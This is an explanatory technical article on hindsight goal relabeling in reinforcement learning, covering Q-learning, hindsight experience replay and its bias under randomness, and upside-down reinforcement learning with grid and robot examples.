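# Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and Hindsight Goal Relabeling

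## Reinforcement learning, goals and relabeling in hindsight

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Most early attempts fail, and an attempt that earns no score teaches the agent very little. Hindsight relabeling lets the agent learn from those attempts too. After an attempt, the learning algorithm records the outcome the agent achieved as if it had been the goal from the start, then learns from the altered record. Some methods use relabeling to aid conventional reinforcement learning, while upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL), a method from 2019, relies on it completely. A UDRL agent learns to carry out commands such as "collect this much reward in this many steps" by training on segments of its own past behavior, each labeled afterwards with its outcome.

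### The basic terms on a small grid

A robot on a four-by-four grid illustrates the basic terms. The squares are numbered by column and row from the southwest corner. The robot starts at (1,1) and has to reach the opposite corner, (4,4), called A. Its *state* is the square it stands on. Its *actions* are north, south, east and west; each moves it one square, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the grid. Since the state and action together determine the next state, this is a *deterministic environment*. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that here is 1 for arriving at A and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the robot reaches A or has made six moves, the length of the shortest route. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode is a *trajectory*, a continuous part of it is a *segment*, and the total reward over either is the *return*.

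A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an untrained robot on a grid might choose each of the four directions a quarter of the time in every square. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* that improving a policy is difficult because the agent observes the immediate reward and the next state but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run.

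Many algorithms deal with this by estimating a *Q-value* for each pair of state and action, meaning the return to expect after taking that action in that state and following a given policy from then on. An agent with good Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one. The best-known algorithm for learning them, Q-learning, makes a correction after every move from a state s, by an action a, to a state s′ with reward r:

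Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The following example uses γ = 0.9 and α = 1 on the grid and ignores the six-move limit. Moving north from (4,3) takes the robot to A, so the Q-value of that move becomes 1. Moving north from (4,2) earns no reward, but it leads to a square whose best Q-value is 1, so the Q-value of that move becomes 0.9. One square further back, the value is 0.81. Training a value estimate on targets computed from other value estimates, as with the 0.9 here, is called *bootstrapping*. It spreads the effect of a single reward backward to the squares from which the robot can reach it.

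*Behavioral cloning* needs no rewards. A person steers the robot to A a few times, and supervised learning (training on inputs paired with the right outputs) fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. The policy is weak in states the person never visited. If the person always went east along the southern edge and then north, the records hold no example of what to do at (2,3), where the robot might end up by mistake. Barto and Dietterich made the same point about a car in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004). A cloned driver that is right 99.99 percent of the time can still put its wheels off the road, a position its human teacher never got into, and from there it may well crash.

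### Why a distant goal stalls learning

Rewards like the one at A are *sparse*, meaning that almost every move earns zero. A robot that chooses directions at random reaches A in six moves only if it makes three moves north and three east, in any order. Twenty of the 4,096 possible sequences do that, about one in 205. On a ten-by-ten floor with an eighteen-move limit, the odds fall to roughly one in 1.4 million. If all the Q-values start at zero, they stay there until the robot first reaches A, because the bracket in the update rule comes to 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 after every unrewarded move.

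Better exploration can help a lot. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment, devised by Whitehead, in which a row of n states leads to a goal. Random exploration takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once, but an agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs only about n² steps. On a grid of 3,277 squares, Q-learning with a similar optimistic assumption still took 531,000 steps to converge.

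The usual remedy is to *shape* the reward, for instance by rewarding the robot more the closer it gets to A. But somebody has to design the shaping, and it can mislead the robot. If there is a wall in front of A, the squares nearest to A in a straight line may be dead ends. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated cost terms.

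### Relabeling one failed trajectory

Suppose the robot sets out for A and goes east, east, north, west, north, east. It ends two moves short of A, at (3,3), which we will call B.

| Move | From | Action | To | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | east | (2,1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2,1) | east | (3,1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (3,1) | north | (3,2) | 0 | 0 |
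| 4 | (3,2) | west | (2,2) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (2,2) | north | (2,3) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (2,3) | east | (3,3), square B | 0 | 1 |

With A as the goal, all six rewards are zero, but the same six moves are a complete example of how to get from (1,1) to B. Hindsight relabeling replaces A with B as the goal and, if the method uses rewards, recomputes them. It leaves the squares and actions unchanged. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

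The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects only which moves the robot chooses, not where they lead. Moving east from (1,1) leads to (2,1) whatever the goal. The algorithm still needs a way to determine which goal a given state satisfies and, if it uses rewards, to compute them for the substituted goal, but both are easy on a grid.

Examples about B are of little use to a robot that can only head for A. The agent therefore needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the goal as an input along with the state, so that a single policy covers trips to all sixteen squares. Trips to B may then help the agent learn to reach A, since much of the route is the same. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that an agent using a neural network instead of a table can even learn to reach a goal it never reached in training.

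One trajectory provides more than one example. The robot reached (3,2) after three moves, so its first three actions are an example of how to get there. Pairing every square on the route with every later one gives 21 examples from six moves, and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, counts roughly half a million from a trial of 1,000 steps. The outcome can also be a return. If some squares gave small rewards, the same record would be an example of how to collect a return of, say, 3 in six moves. A *command* is the outcome the policy receives as input, whether a goal state or a desired return, and the *horizon* is the number of steps within which the agent is to fulfill it.

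### Maximizing a value or imitating an action

What to do with the relabeled record is a separate choice, and it divides the subject in two.

An algorithm can use the record to train a goal-conditioned value function, Q(s, a, g), and then take the action with the highest value for the current goal. *Hindsight experience replay* (HER), from Andrychowicz's group, works this way. With B as the goal, and again with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the robot's last move gets the value 1, the move before it 0.9, and the westward move from (3,2) 0.81. The westward move was a detour, because B lies directly north of (3,2). Once another episode includes the northward move, that move's value for B becomes 1, and the agent prefers it from then on.

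The alternative is to treat the robot's actions as if an expert had taken them on the way to B, and to train a policy to predict them. This is behavioral cloning on relabeled data with the achieved outcome as an extra input, or *outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning* (OCBC). UDRL is a form of OCBC whose commands specify return and horizon. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) is another form, which uses goal states as commands. With OCBC, the policy learns the detour too. If it has seen only this one trajectory, it goes west from (3,2) when commanded to reach B. Adding the horizon to the command partly fixes this. Going west, north and then east does reach B on time when three moves are left, and a record of the direct move north would have a different label, "B in one move".

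A Q-value update assumes only that the move happened and led where it did, while cloning also assumes that the action was a good one for producing the outcome. That extra assumption is fairly safe in a deterministic environment, at least in the sense that the same actions from the same square would produce the same outcome. On a slippery floor, the robot might have slid onto B by luck, and cloning would copy the lucky action just as it would copy a sound one.

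In exchange, imitation offers simpler training. The target for each example is an action the agent took, which never changes, whereas bootstrapped targets change with the network that produces them. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GCSL, and *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) both argue for imitation on the grounds that conventional methods are unstable and sensitive to their settings. The advantage may be smaller when the agent keeps gathering new data with the policy it has just trained. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) favors the approach but grants that repeated supervised learning of this kind may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

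### From Kaelbling to the proposals of 2019

Relabeling began in methods that learn value functions. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) studies agents whose goals keep changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after every trip. Its algorithm, DG learning (for "distance to goal"), stores an estimate DG(s, a, g) for every state s, action a and goal g. This is the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent begins with a and acts optimally afterwards. After a move from s to s′, the algorithm shifts DG(s, a, g) toward 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g), which is one step plus the shortest estimated distance from s′ to g. The distance from a goal to itself is zero.

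The relabeling comes from an extension that Kaelbling calls all-goals updating in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*. The calculation doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing, so the algorithm can run it for every possible goal after every move. On the sixteen-square floor, the robot's westward move from (3,2) would update sixteen numbers, only one of which concerns A. She reports that DG learning with this extension needed an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning to learn to reach changing goals.

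The drawback is the table's size. It has an entry for every combination of start, action and goal, which makes 1,024 entries for the small floor and about 43 million for a grid of 3,277 squares. Where updating every goal takes too much computation, Kaelbling suggests updating only a subset, chosen at random or by some system. Relabeling with outcomes the agent has just reached is one such system, and it works well for sparse rewards because every goal it picks comes with at least one success. Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI did roughly this in 2017, when they revived the idea with neural networks instead of a table. They trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, using a reward that depended only on whether the object was in place.

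Researchers had long asked whether supervised learning alone could solve reinforcement learning problems, and the accepted answer was no. Turning a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem is easy, because the negative of the prediction error can serve as the reward. Barto and Dietterich wrote of the reverse conversion, "In general, there is no way to do this." Their reason was that supervised learning reconstructs an unknown function from examples of its output, while reinforcement learning has to find the input that earns the highest reward, and the feedback never identifies that input as the best. They acknowledged that newer formulations might blur the distinction.

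In December 2019 several researchers published attempts at it anyway. Schmidhuber's report, which lists drafts going back to December 2017, set out the principle of UDRL. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned it into a working algorithm in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, whose introduction quotes Barto and Dietterich's sentence. Ghosh and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, published GCSL the same month. Kumar and colleagues, also at Berkeley, followed at the end of December with policies that take a desired return or a related measure as input. They describe the UDRL papers as concurrent with their own. The Swiss and Californian proposals do seem independent of each other, but the two Californian papers are not, since Sergey Levine is an author of both and the later one cites the earlier. Ghosh and colleagues point to work from earlier in 2019 that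 had already imitated relabeled data, using recordings of human play and demonstrations. They added an agent that starts from scratch and imitates only itself.

The 2004 remark still holds if read strictly. Relabeling supplies correct actions for outcomes the agent has already produced, but Barto and Dietterich were asking how to find the action that leads to the best possible outcome, which the agent may never have produced. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that UDRL does not formally maximize expected return. Their agents reach high returns in practice because the algorithm trains on the best trajectories and commands returns at or somewhat above the average of the best so far. Improvement then depends on chance and on the network's ability to generalize. Kumar and colleagues reported that their similar method still performed significantly worse than the best conventional algorithms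 of the time.

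## Hindsight experience replay

HER adds one step to an existing algorithm for learning Q-values. The algorithm must use *experience replay*, which stores the agent's transitions (each one a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Andrychowicz and colleagues add extra copies of every transition to the buffer, each with a different goal and a reward recalculated for that goal.

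### The algorithm step by step

1. The algorithm draws a start state and a goal g. The agent acts until the episode ends, following its current goal-conditioned policy with some random noise for exploration.
2. The algorithm stores every transition with the goal g and the reward for g, as in ordinary experience replay.
3. For each transition it also picks one or more substitute goals from states the agent has reached.
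4. For each substitute g′ it computes the reward that the transition would have earned if g′ had been the goal, and stores another copy with g′ and that reward.
5. It draws random batches from the buffer and updates the value function on them.

The update is the Q-learning rule with the goal as an extra input. For a copy labeled g′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, g′) toward

r(s, a, g′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g′)

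In the original experiments, the reward is −1 for every step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 otherwise, so the agent that reaches the goal soonest gets the highest return.

Q-learning can use relabeled copies because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms learn only about the policy that produced the data. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) lists combining HER with on-policy algorithms as an open problem.

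Step 3 doesn't specify which goals to substitute, and Andrychowicz et al. compared four strategies for choosing them. The table applies each strategy to one transition from the previous section's failed trip, in which the robot set out for A but ended at B, the square (3,3). The transition is the robot's third move, north from (3,1) to (3,2).

| Strategy | Source of the substitute goals | Candidates for the third move |
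|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode | (3,3) |
| Future | k random states from later in the episode | (3,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the episode | The same four, and (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far | Any square the robot has ever visited |

On two of the group's three robot tasks, every strategy except "random" worked almost perfectly. On the third and hardest task, only "future" did, with k at 4 or 8. A plausible reason is that "future" never pairs a move with a square the robot had already left, and it often picks goals only a few moves away. Larger values of k made the results worse because a smaller share of the copies keep the goal the agent was actually given. That share is a fifth with k = 4 and a ninth with k = 8.

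### Flipping bits

The paper introduces HER with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. Every episode has a random starting row, a random target row and n moves.

In an example with n = 4, the agent starts at 0110 and the target is 1011. The agent flips bit 3, then bit 1, bit 4 and bit 3 again, which takes it through 0100, 1100 and 1101 to 1111. It never reaches the target, so all four rewards are −1. With 1111 as the substitute goal, the rewards become −1, −1, −1 and 0, and bootstrapping can spread information from the final reward back to earlier steps.

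With four bits, the agent would soon succeed by luck anyway. But the number of rows doubles with every additional bit, while an episode visits at most n new ones. An agent that knows nothing about the task has at best a 1 in 630 chance of hitting the target in an episode with 13 bits, and at best a 1 in 22 trillion chance with 50. Without a success, the Q-values guide the agent no better than they did on the grid. Bonuses for visiting new states don't help much, because the agent already sees new states all the time and there are too many of them.

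Andrychowicz and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It solved the puzzle up to 13 bits without relabeling and easily solved up to 50 with HER. At 50 bits, the agent could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible targets, so the network must have learned something close to the general rule of flipping a bit where the row and the target differ.

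### The robot-arm experiments

The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm, with its fingers locked, has to move a box across a table. In the sliding task, it has to hit a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, it has to lift a box to a point in the air. Since the arm's movements are continuous, the group replaced DQN with DDPG, which trains a second network to output the action with the highest Q-value.

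DDPG without relabeling solved none of the three tasks in five runs on each. A version with an exploration bonus made some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 centimeters of the target, or 20 for sliding. HER also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but learning was faster with varied targets. The paper therefore recommends training on many goals even when only one matters.

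In the pick-and-place task, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, because the group couldn't train a policy otherwise. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table.

The group also tried shaped rewards based on the object's distance from the target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with them, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all, presumably because clumsy early contact reduced their reward. A year later, Plappert and colleagues found that HER agents could learn from distance-based rewards on similar tasks, although they did better with sparse ones. The complete failure in 2017 may therefore have been due more to the particular formulas and settings than to shaping itself.

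The group also moved a pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a physical arm without further training. It succeeded in two of five trials, because it had not been trained with small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After retraining with random errors of about a centimeter, it succeeded in all five. Five trials is a small number, but enough to show that the policy could work outside the simulator.

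Plappert's group then used a simulated hand with 24 joints, which had to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a given orientation. HER agents learned partly successful policies for all three objects but did not solve the pen task. Plain DDPG often learned nothing. HER has since become the standard form of relabeling for value learning and was a baseline for GCSL.

### What HER assumes about goals

HER requires a reward function that works for any goal and a map from each state to a goal that state satisfies. Both were easy to supply on the grid. For the robot arm, the map simply returns the object's position.

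The method can fail if the map from states to goals is badly chosen. If the goal is the complete state, the agent has to reproduce every detail of it, including irrelevant ones. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) gives an example from OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching agents, where a robot has to move a cube to a target. A distance estimate trained on complete states stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached the target, because the arm's posture and the cube's rotation still differed from those in the goal state. Relabeling with sets of states that agree on the relevant quantities raised the average success rate of every learning algorithm in the comparison.

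HER can choose better substitute goals when goals have internal structure. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, applied HER to planning puzzles in which a goal is a list of facts, such as which block stands on which. One version of their algorithm relabels an attempt with the part of the goal the agent achieved, such as the finished part of a tower. Another keeps the goal's pattern but swaps the block names, so it can use a tower built from the wrong blocks. Both versions worked well on large puzzles because the relabeled goals started easy and grew harder as the agent improved.

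Some goals have no suitable map from states to goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that many different states count as "the dishes are clean", and that one state can satisfy several goals at once. They work with Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode. The agent never sees the same observation twice, so past states are useless as goals. The researchers instead wrote a list of 512 conditions, such as standing next to a tree. Instructions in ordinary language raise a similar problem, because someone has to describe what the agent did.

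HER also cannot relabel a trajectory with a goal that the agent never reached. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fetch certain objects in a maze, then tested them on others that lay off the trained routes. In one test, the HER agent succeeded 5.56 percent of the time, compared with 97.74 percent for an agent that had used a model of the maze to practice trips to the other objects.

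### The objective stays the same

HER changes the training data but not the objective. An agent trained with HER still looks for the policy with the highest expected return for whatever goal it receives, like any other Q-learning agent.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning in deterministic environments, provided that the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. The correct Q-values are a fixed point of the procedure, so an agent that has found them will, on average, keep them. Relabeling doesn't change the Q-values the algorithm should learn, but it does change how often the algorithm trains on each combination of state, action and goal. That affects how fast the agent learns and, with a neural network, may affect the quality of the approximation.

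### Why lucky transitions count too much

In stochastic environments, HER biases the learned values. It selects the substitute goal based on the trajectory's outcome, so transitions that led to a goal by chance are overrepresented in the data for that goal.

Suppose a robot can reach a goal G by an icy shortcut or a longer route. The shortcut takes one move and reaches G a quarter of the time; otherwise the robot slides into a ditch and stays there. The longer route takes six moves and always reaches G. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.25 and the longer route has 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the robot should take the longer route.

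Suppose the robot tries the shortcut 100 times with G as its goal, and HER uses the "future" strategy with k = 4. HER then stores every move in the buffer five times, once with the original goal and four times with a substitute.

| Result of the shortcut | Attempts | Copies labeled G | Copies labeled "ditch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches G | 25 | 125 | 0 |
| The robot slides into the ditch | 75 | 75 | 300 |

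The buffer holds 200 copies of the shortcut with the label G, and 125 of them are successes. The estimated value is 125/200, or 0.625, higher than the 0.59 for the long way, so the robot takes the icy shortcut and fails three times out of four. Most copies of the failures carry the label "ditch", so they count as evidence that the shortcut leads to the ditch. With k = 8 the estimate rises to 0.75, and it would be 1 if HER kept no copies with the original goal.

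Plappert and colleagues, several of whom had worked on HER, discussed this flaw in their list of open problems. They imagined an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight this action looks perfect, because whatever state the agent lands in becomes the goal. They thought the flaw could in theory make training impossible in an extremely random environment. They hadn't noticed it in practice, which isn't surprising because their tasks were close to deterministic. They suggested *importance sampling*, which weights each example to correct for how often it appears, but expected the weights to make learning too noisy.

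Blier and Ollivier turned the thought experiment into a theorem. They take any finite environment and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER then overestimates the value of that action for every goal and every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time.

### Correcting the bias and what it costs

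Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, worked out the size of the distortion. In simplified notation, the next states that HER sees under a substitute goal g follow the distribution

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | s′) is the chance that HER picks g as the substitute if the agent lands in s′, and P(g | s, a) is the same chance before the agent knows where it will land. On the ice, the chance of picking G is 1 after a success, 0 after a slide into the ditch and 0.25 beforehand. The fraction is 1/0.25 = 4 for a success, which turns the true success rate of 25 percent into 100 percent.

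Dividing by that fraction cannot undo the distortion here, because the failures never appear under G and so cannot be reweighted. USHER therefore mixes in some goals drawn at random, regardless of the outcome. If a tenth of the examples for G come from such draws, successes make up 92.5 percent of the mixture. The formula then gives each success a weight of about 0.27 and each failure a weight of 10, which returns the weighted success rate to 25 percent.

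To calculate the weights, the algorithm has to learn how likely each goal is to come up as a substitute, so it needs an additional network output and about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Large weights also make learning noisy, as Plappert's group had feared. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited the weights, and performance was best when they were kept between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. A failure on the ice that should have a weight of 10 would get 1.3, which would leave most of the bias in place. The proof of unbiasedness applies to the algorithm without these limits, so it doesn't cover the version that performed best. The proof also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

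Even so, the experiments mostly favor the correction. In a grid where the short route crossed an area with a 75 percent chance of stopping the robot, HER took that route, while USHER and ordinary Q-learning went around. In a driving task, the HER agent learned to run a red light, while the USHER agent waited. A simulated robot that threw balls in occasional wind hit its target 75 percent of the time with USHER and 55 percent with HER. A physical wheeled robot succeeded in six of ten trials with USHER and four of ten with HER, but that is too few trials to prove much. USHER did as well as HER on the deterministic arm tasks, so the correction seems to increase computing time more than it reduces performance.

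Blier and Ollivier had proposed a different remedy that calculates the reward's contribution exactly, without relabeling with later states. It is unbiased, but its updates vary more than HER's, and USHER clearly outperformed it on a simple reaching task. *GTRL* (2026) returns to weighting for a newer kind of value learning and gives less weight to chance outcomes that landed close to the goal and more to those that landed far away. This takes one extra pass through the existing network and requires no new one.

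### Value learning with relabeled goals in 2025 and 2026

Matthews and colleagues avoid choosing a substitute goal by returning to Kaelbling's idea of updating the values for every goal after every move. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions for all goals at once. With 512 goals, training LEO was only 34 percent slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabeling each transition 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO. Updating all goals should also avoid the bias in the ice example, because every slide into the ditch counts as a failure to reach G. However, the method requires a finite list of goals.

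LEO did well on hard goals but, to the researchers' surprise, sometimes did worse than conventional networks on easy ones. They suspect this is because LEO spreads its capacity over all 512 goals, whereas a network that receives the goal as an input can concentrate on that one. Their best agents use LEO as a teacher for a conventional goal-conditioned network.

*Contrastive reinforcement learning* departs further from hindsight experience replay. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a network to tell states that came later in the same trajectory from states that didn't. The network maps a state and action to one vector and a possible goal to another, and the inner product of the two vectors is a score. After training, the score corresponds to a goal-conditioned value function, and the agent learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal.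 Later states of the trajectory still serve as goals, but as examples for a classifier, and the method needs no separate reward.

A contrastive network learns how often a goal follows an action, so the 75 slides into the ditch lower the shortcut's score for G. This effect disappears if the data doesn't record the accidents. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) analyzes episodes that end at the moment of failure, where the algorithm uses only states from before the failure as goals. The probability of failure is then wrongly assigned to the remaining goals, so the agent overestimates its chances of reaching them. The error is larger for shorter trajectories.

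Contrastive learning has also benefited from much deeper networks. Most reinforcement learning research uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) reports that increasing depth to as many as 1,024 layers improved performance by 2 to 50 times on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The agents had no demonstrations or rewards. The deeper networks produced new kinds of behavior as well as higher success rates. The agents still learn to maximize a quantity, the likelihood of reaching the goal they are given.

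Other recent work keeps the value function but drops bootstrapping. *VPFlow* (2026), which learns from fixed datasets, computes the target for a state only from d, the number of steps the trajectory took from that state to the relabeled goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the target is γᵈ. This is simpler than bootstrapping and perhaps easier to scale, but the target reflects the route the agent took, including any detours, and comes only from trajectories that reached the goal.

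*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds imitation to the maximizing approach. Its policy maximizes the Q-value minus two weighted penalties. The first grows when the policy gives a low probability to the action that led to a relabeled goal, which is behavioral cloning on relabeled data. Cloning provides no training signal for a goal that the agent has never reached from its current state, and the second penalty is meant to fill that gap. It pulls the policy toward an average of what it would do for various goals visited along past trajectories, on the assumption that some of those goals lie on the way to the new one. If both weights are zero, the policy only maximizes the Q-value, while a very large weight on the first penalty would make it imitate the actions in its relabeled data. Lei and colleagues report more efficient learning than earlier combinations of HER and imitation on navigation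 and manipulation tasks.

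## Upside-down reinforcement learning

Unlike HER and related methods, UDRL does not use a value function. Its central component, the *behavior function*, takes a state, a desired return and a horizon as input and outputs a probability for each action. The method is called "upside-down" because it uses return as an input to predict actions, whereas a value function predicts the return of an action. Srivastava and colleagues formally defined the behavior function, and later versions of UDRL build on their algorithm.

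### The behavior function

Let dʳ be the desired return and dʰ the desired horizon. For an agent in state s that follows a policy π, the behavior function is

B(a, s, dʳ, dʰ) = P(A = a | R = dʳ, S = s; π)

where A is the agent's next action and R is the return it collects over the next dʰ steps. In other words, of all the times the agent was in s and went on to collect exactly dʳ in dʰ steps, B is the share in which it started with action a. The dʳ in this formula is an amount the agent really collected, whereas a Q-value is an average over what might happen.

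If there are only finitely many states and actions, counting gives an estimate:

B(a, s, dʳ, dʰ) = Nₐ(s, dʳ, dʰ) / N(s, dʳ, dʰ)

N is the number of segments in the data that start in s, last dʰ steps and have return dʳ. Nₐ is the number of those that begin with a. If 20 segments from some square had a return of 3 in four steps, and 15 of them began with a move north, an agent given that command goes north with probability 0.75. The agent may have gone north far more often than anywhere else, so this doesn't mean that going north produces a return of 3 three times out of four.

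Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the behavior function with a deterministic environment of four states. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ with a reward of 2, and action a₂ leads to s₂ with a reward of 1. From s₁, action a₃ leads to s₃ with a reward of −1. Episodes end in s₂ or s₃. Written as a table, the complete function has four rows.

| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
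| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

The correct action depends on the horizon. An agent in s₀ commanded to obtain a return of 1 should take a₂ if it has one step, but a₁ if it has two, since a₁ followed by a₃ gives 2 − 1 = 1. Each command in the table has a single correct action. If a₂ also gave a reward of 2, both a₁ and a₂ would satisfy the command in the top row, and the function would have to divide the probability between them.

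Counting soon becomes impractical because it requires a search through all the data for every command, and in an environment with continuous states, probably no earlier segment matches exactly. UDRL therefore trains a neural network to approximate the counts. The input is a segment's return, length and first state, and the target is the segment's first action. The network is also meant to generalize to new commands. For example, an agent that has hit a ball several times with different force should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

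For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, Srivastava's network outputs a normal distribution for each action. This is convenient but can fail. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0.0) or on the right (action 1.0). If both have worked equally often, a network that predicts the average action outputs 0.5, which takes the agent into the obstacle.

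### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between training on old episodes and collecting new ones.

1. The agent plays some episodes with random actions, and the algorithm stores them in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm picks a random episode and a random step in it, then computes the return and the number of steps from there to the end.
3. It trains the network to predict the action at that step from the state and those two numbers. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
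4. It chooses a new command on the basis of the best episodes in the buffer.
5. The agent plays an episode under this command and samples each action from the network's output. After every step, the algorithm subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and 1 from the horizon.
6. The new episodes go into the buffer, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the agent in the four-state environment is in s₀ with the command "a return of 1 in two steps". It takes a₁ and receives 2. Subtracting the reward and the step taken changes the command to "a return of −1 in one step". The table gives a₃ for this command, and the agent finishes with a total return of exactly 1.

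In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, the agent began with 50 random episodes. In each round after that, it made 150 training updates, each on 768 examples, and then ran 20 new episodes.

Step 2 uses only segments that run to the end of an episode, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 examples instead of the half a million that Schmidhuber counted. Srivastava's group accepted having fewer examples because their agents only had to maximize the return up to the end of the episode, and the network had fewer kinds of command to learn.

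Subtracting rewards from the desired return raises it when a reward is negative. If an agent is told to collect 200 and incurs a penalty of 100, it then has to collect 300, which may be impossible. When testing agents, the researchers therefore capped the desired return at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Among common benchmarks, they had seen this problem only in LunarLander.

### Where the pressure toward high returns comes from

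The network's training does not favor high returns. It gives equal weight to predicting the actions that led to a return of 5 and those that led to a return of 500. Srivastava and colleagues added two mechanisms to make the agent improve.

The agent keeps only its best trajectories so far in a buffer, which holds 600 for LunarLander and 50 for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Better episodes replace the worst ones, so the network trains on increasingly good behavior. However, the agent may stop following commands for low returns, because it saw examples of them only at the beginning.

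The other is the choice of commands in step 4. The algorithm takes a fixed number of the best episodes and computes the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns. It draws the desired return uniformly from the range between M and M + S, and sets the horizon to those episodes' average length. If the best three episodes had returns of 180, 200 and 220, the new desired returns would be between 200 and about 216. Any episodes with higher returns than the old ones enter the buffer and raise M for the next round.

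Schmidhuber had suggested asking for as much as twice the highest return ever achieved. The range from M to M + S is more cautious, and Srivastava's group found that badly chosen commands could slow or stop learning. For Swimmer, the best settings they found based the commands on the single best episode. The standard deviation of a single return is zero, so the agent was always asked to match its record, and improvement had to come from randomness in its actions and the environment.

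*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent as a worker and a manager. The worker learns to carry out commands, which is a supervised learning problem. The manager issues the commands and is responsible for maximizing the return. In Srivastava's algorithm, the manager is just the rule about M and S. This description helps show that the maximizing happens outside the network, which also matters for safety arguments about command-following agents.

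### The 2019 experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested UDRL in four environments, with 20 independent runs of every algorithm in each. They tuned all the algorithms by random search, trying between 72 and 256 combinations of settings per environment. They compared UDRL with DQN and A2C on tasks with discrete actions, and with TRPO, PPO and DDPG on continuous ones. A2C, TRPO and PPO adjust the policy directly toward higher returns. The researchers called these algorithms precursors of the state of the art, so the results were evidence that UDRL worked, but not that it beat the best methods of the day.

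| Environment | Task | Steps per run | UDRL's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft by firing its engines | 10 million | Solved; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover | Dodge fireballs in a room from the game Doom | 10 million | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer | Move a three-link robot through a viscous fluid | 5 million | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | Balance a two-link pole on a cart | 5 million | Much slower than the others |

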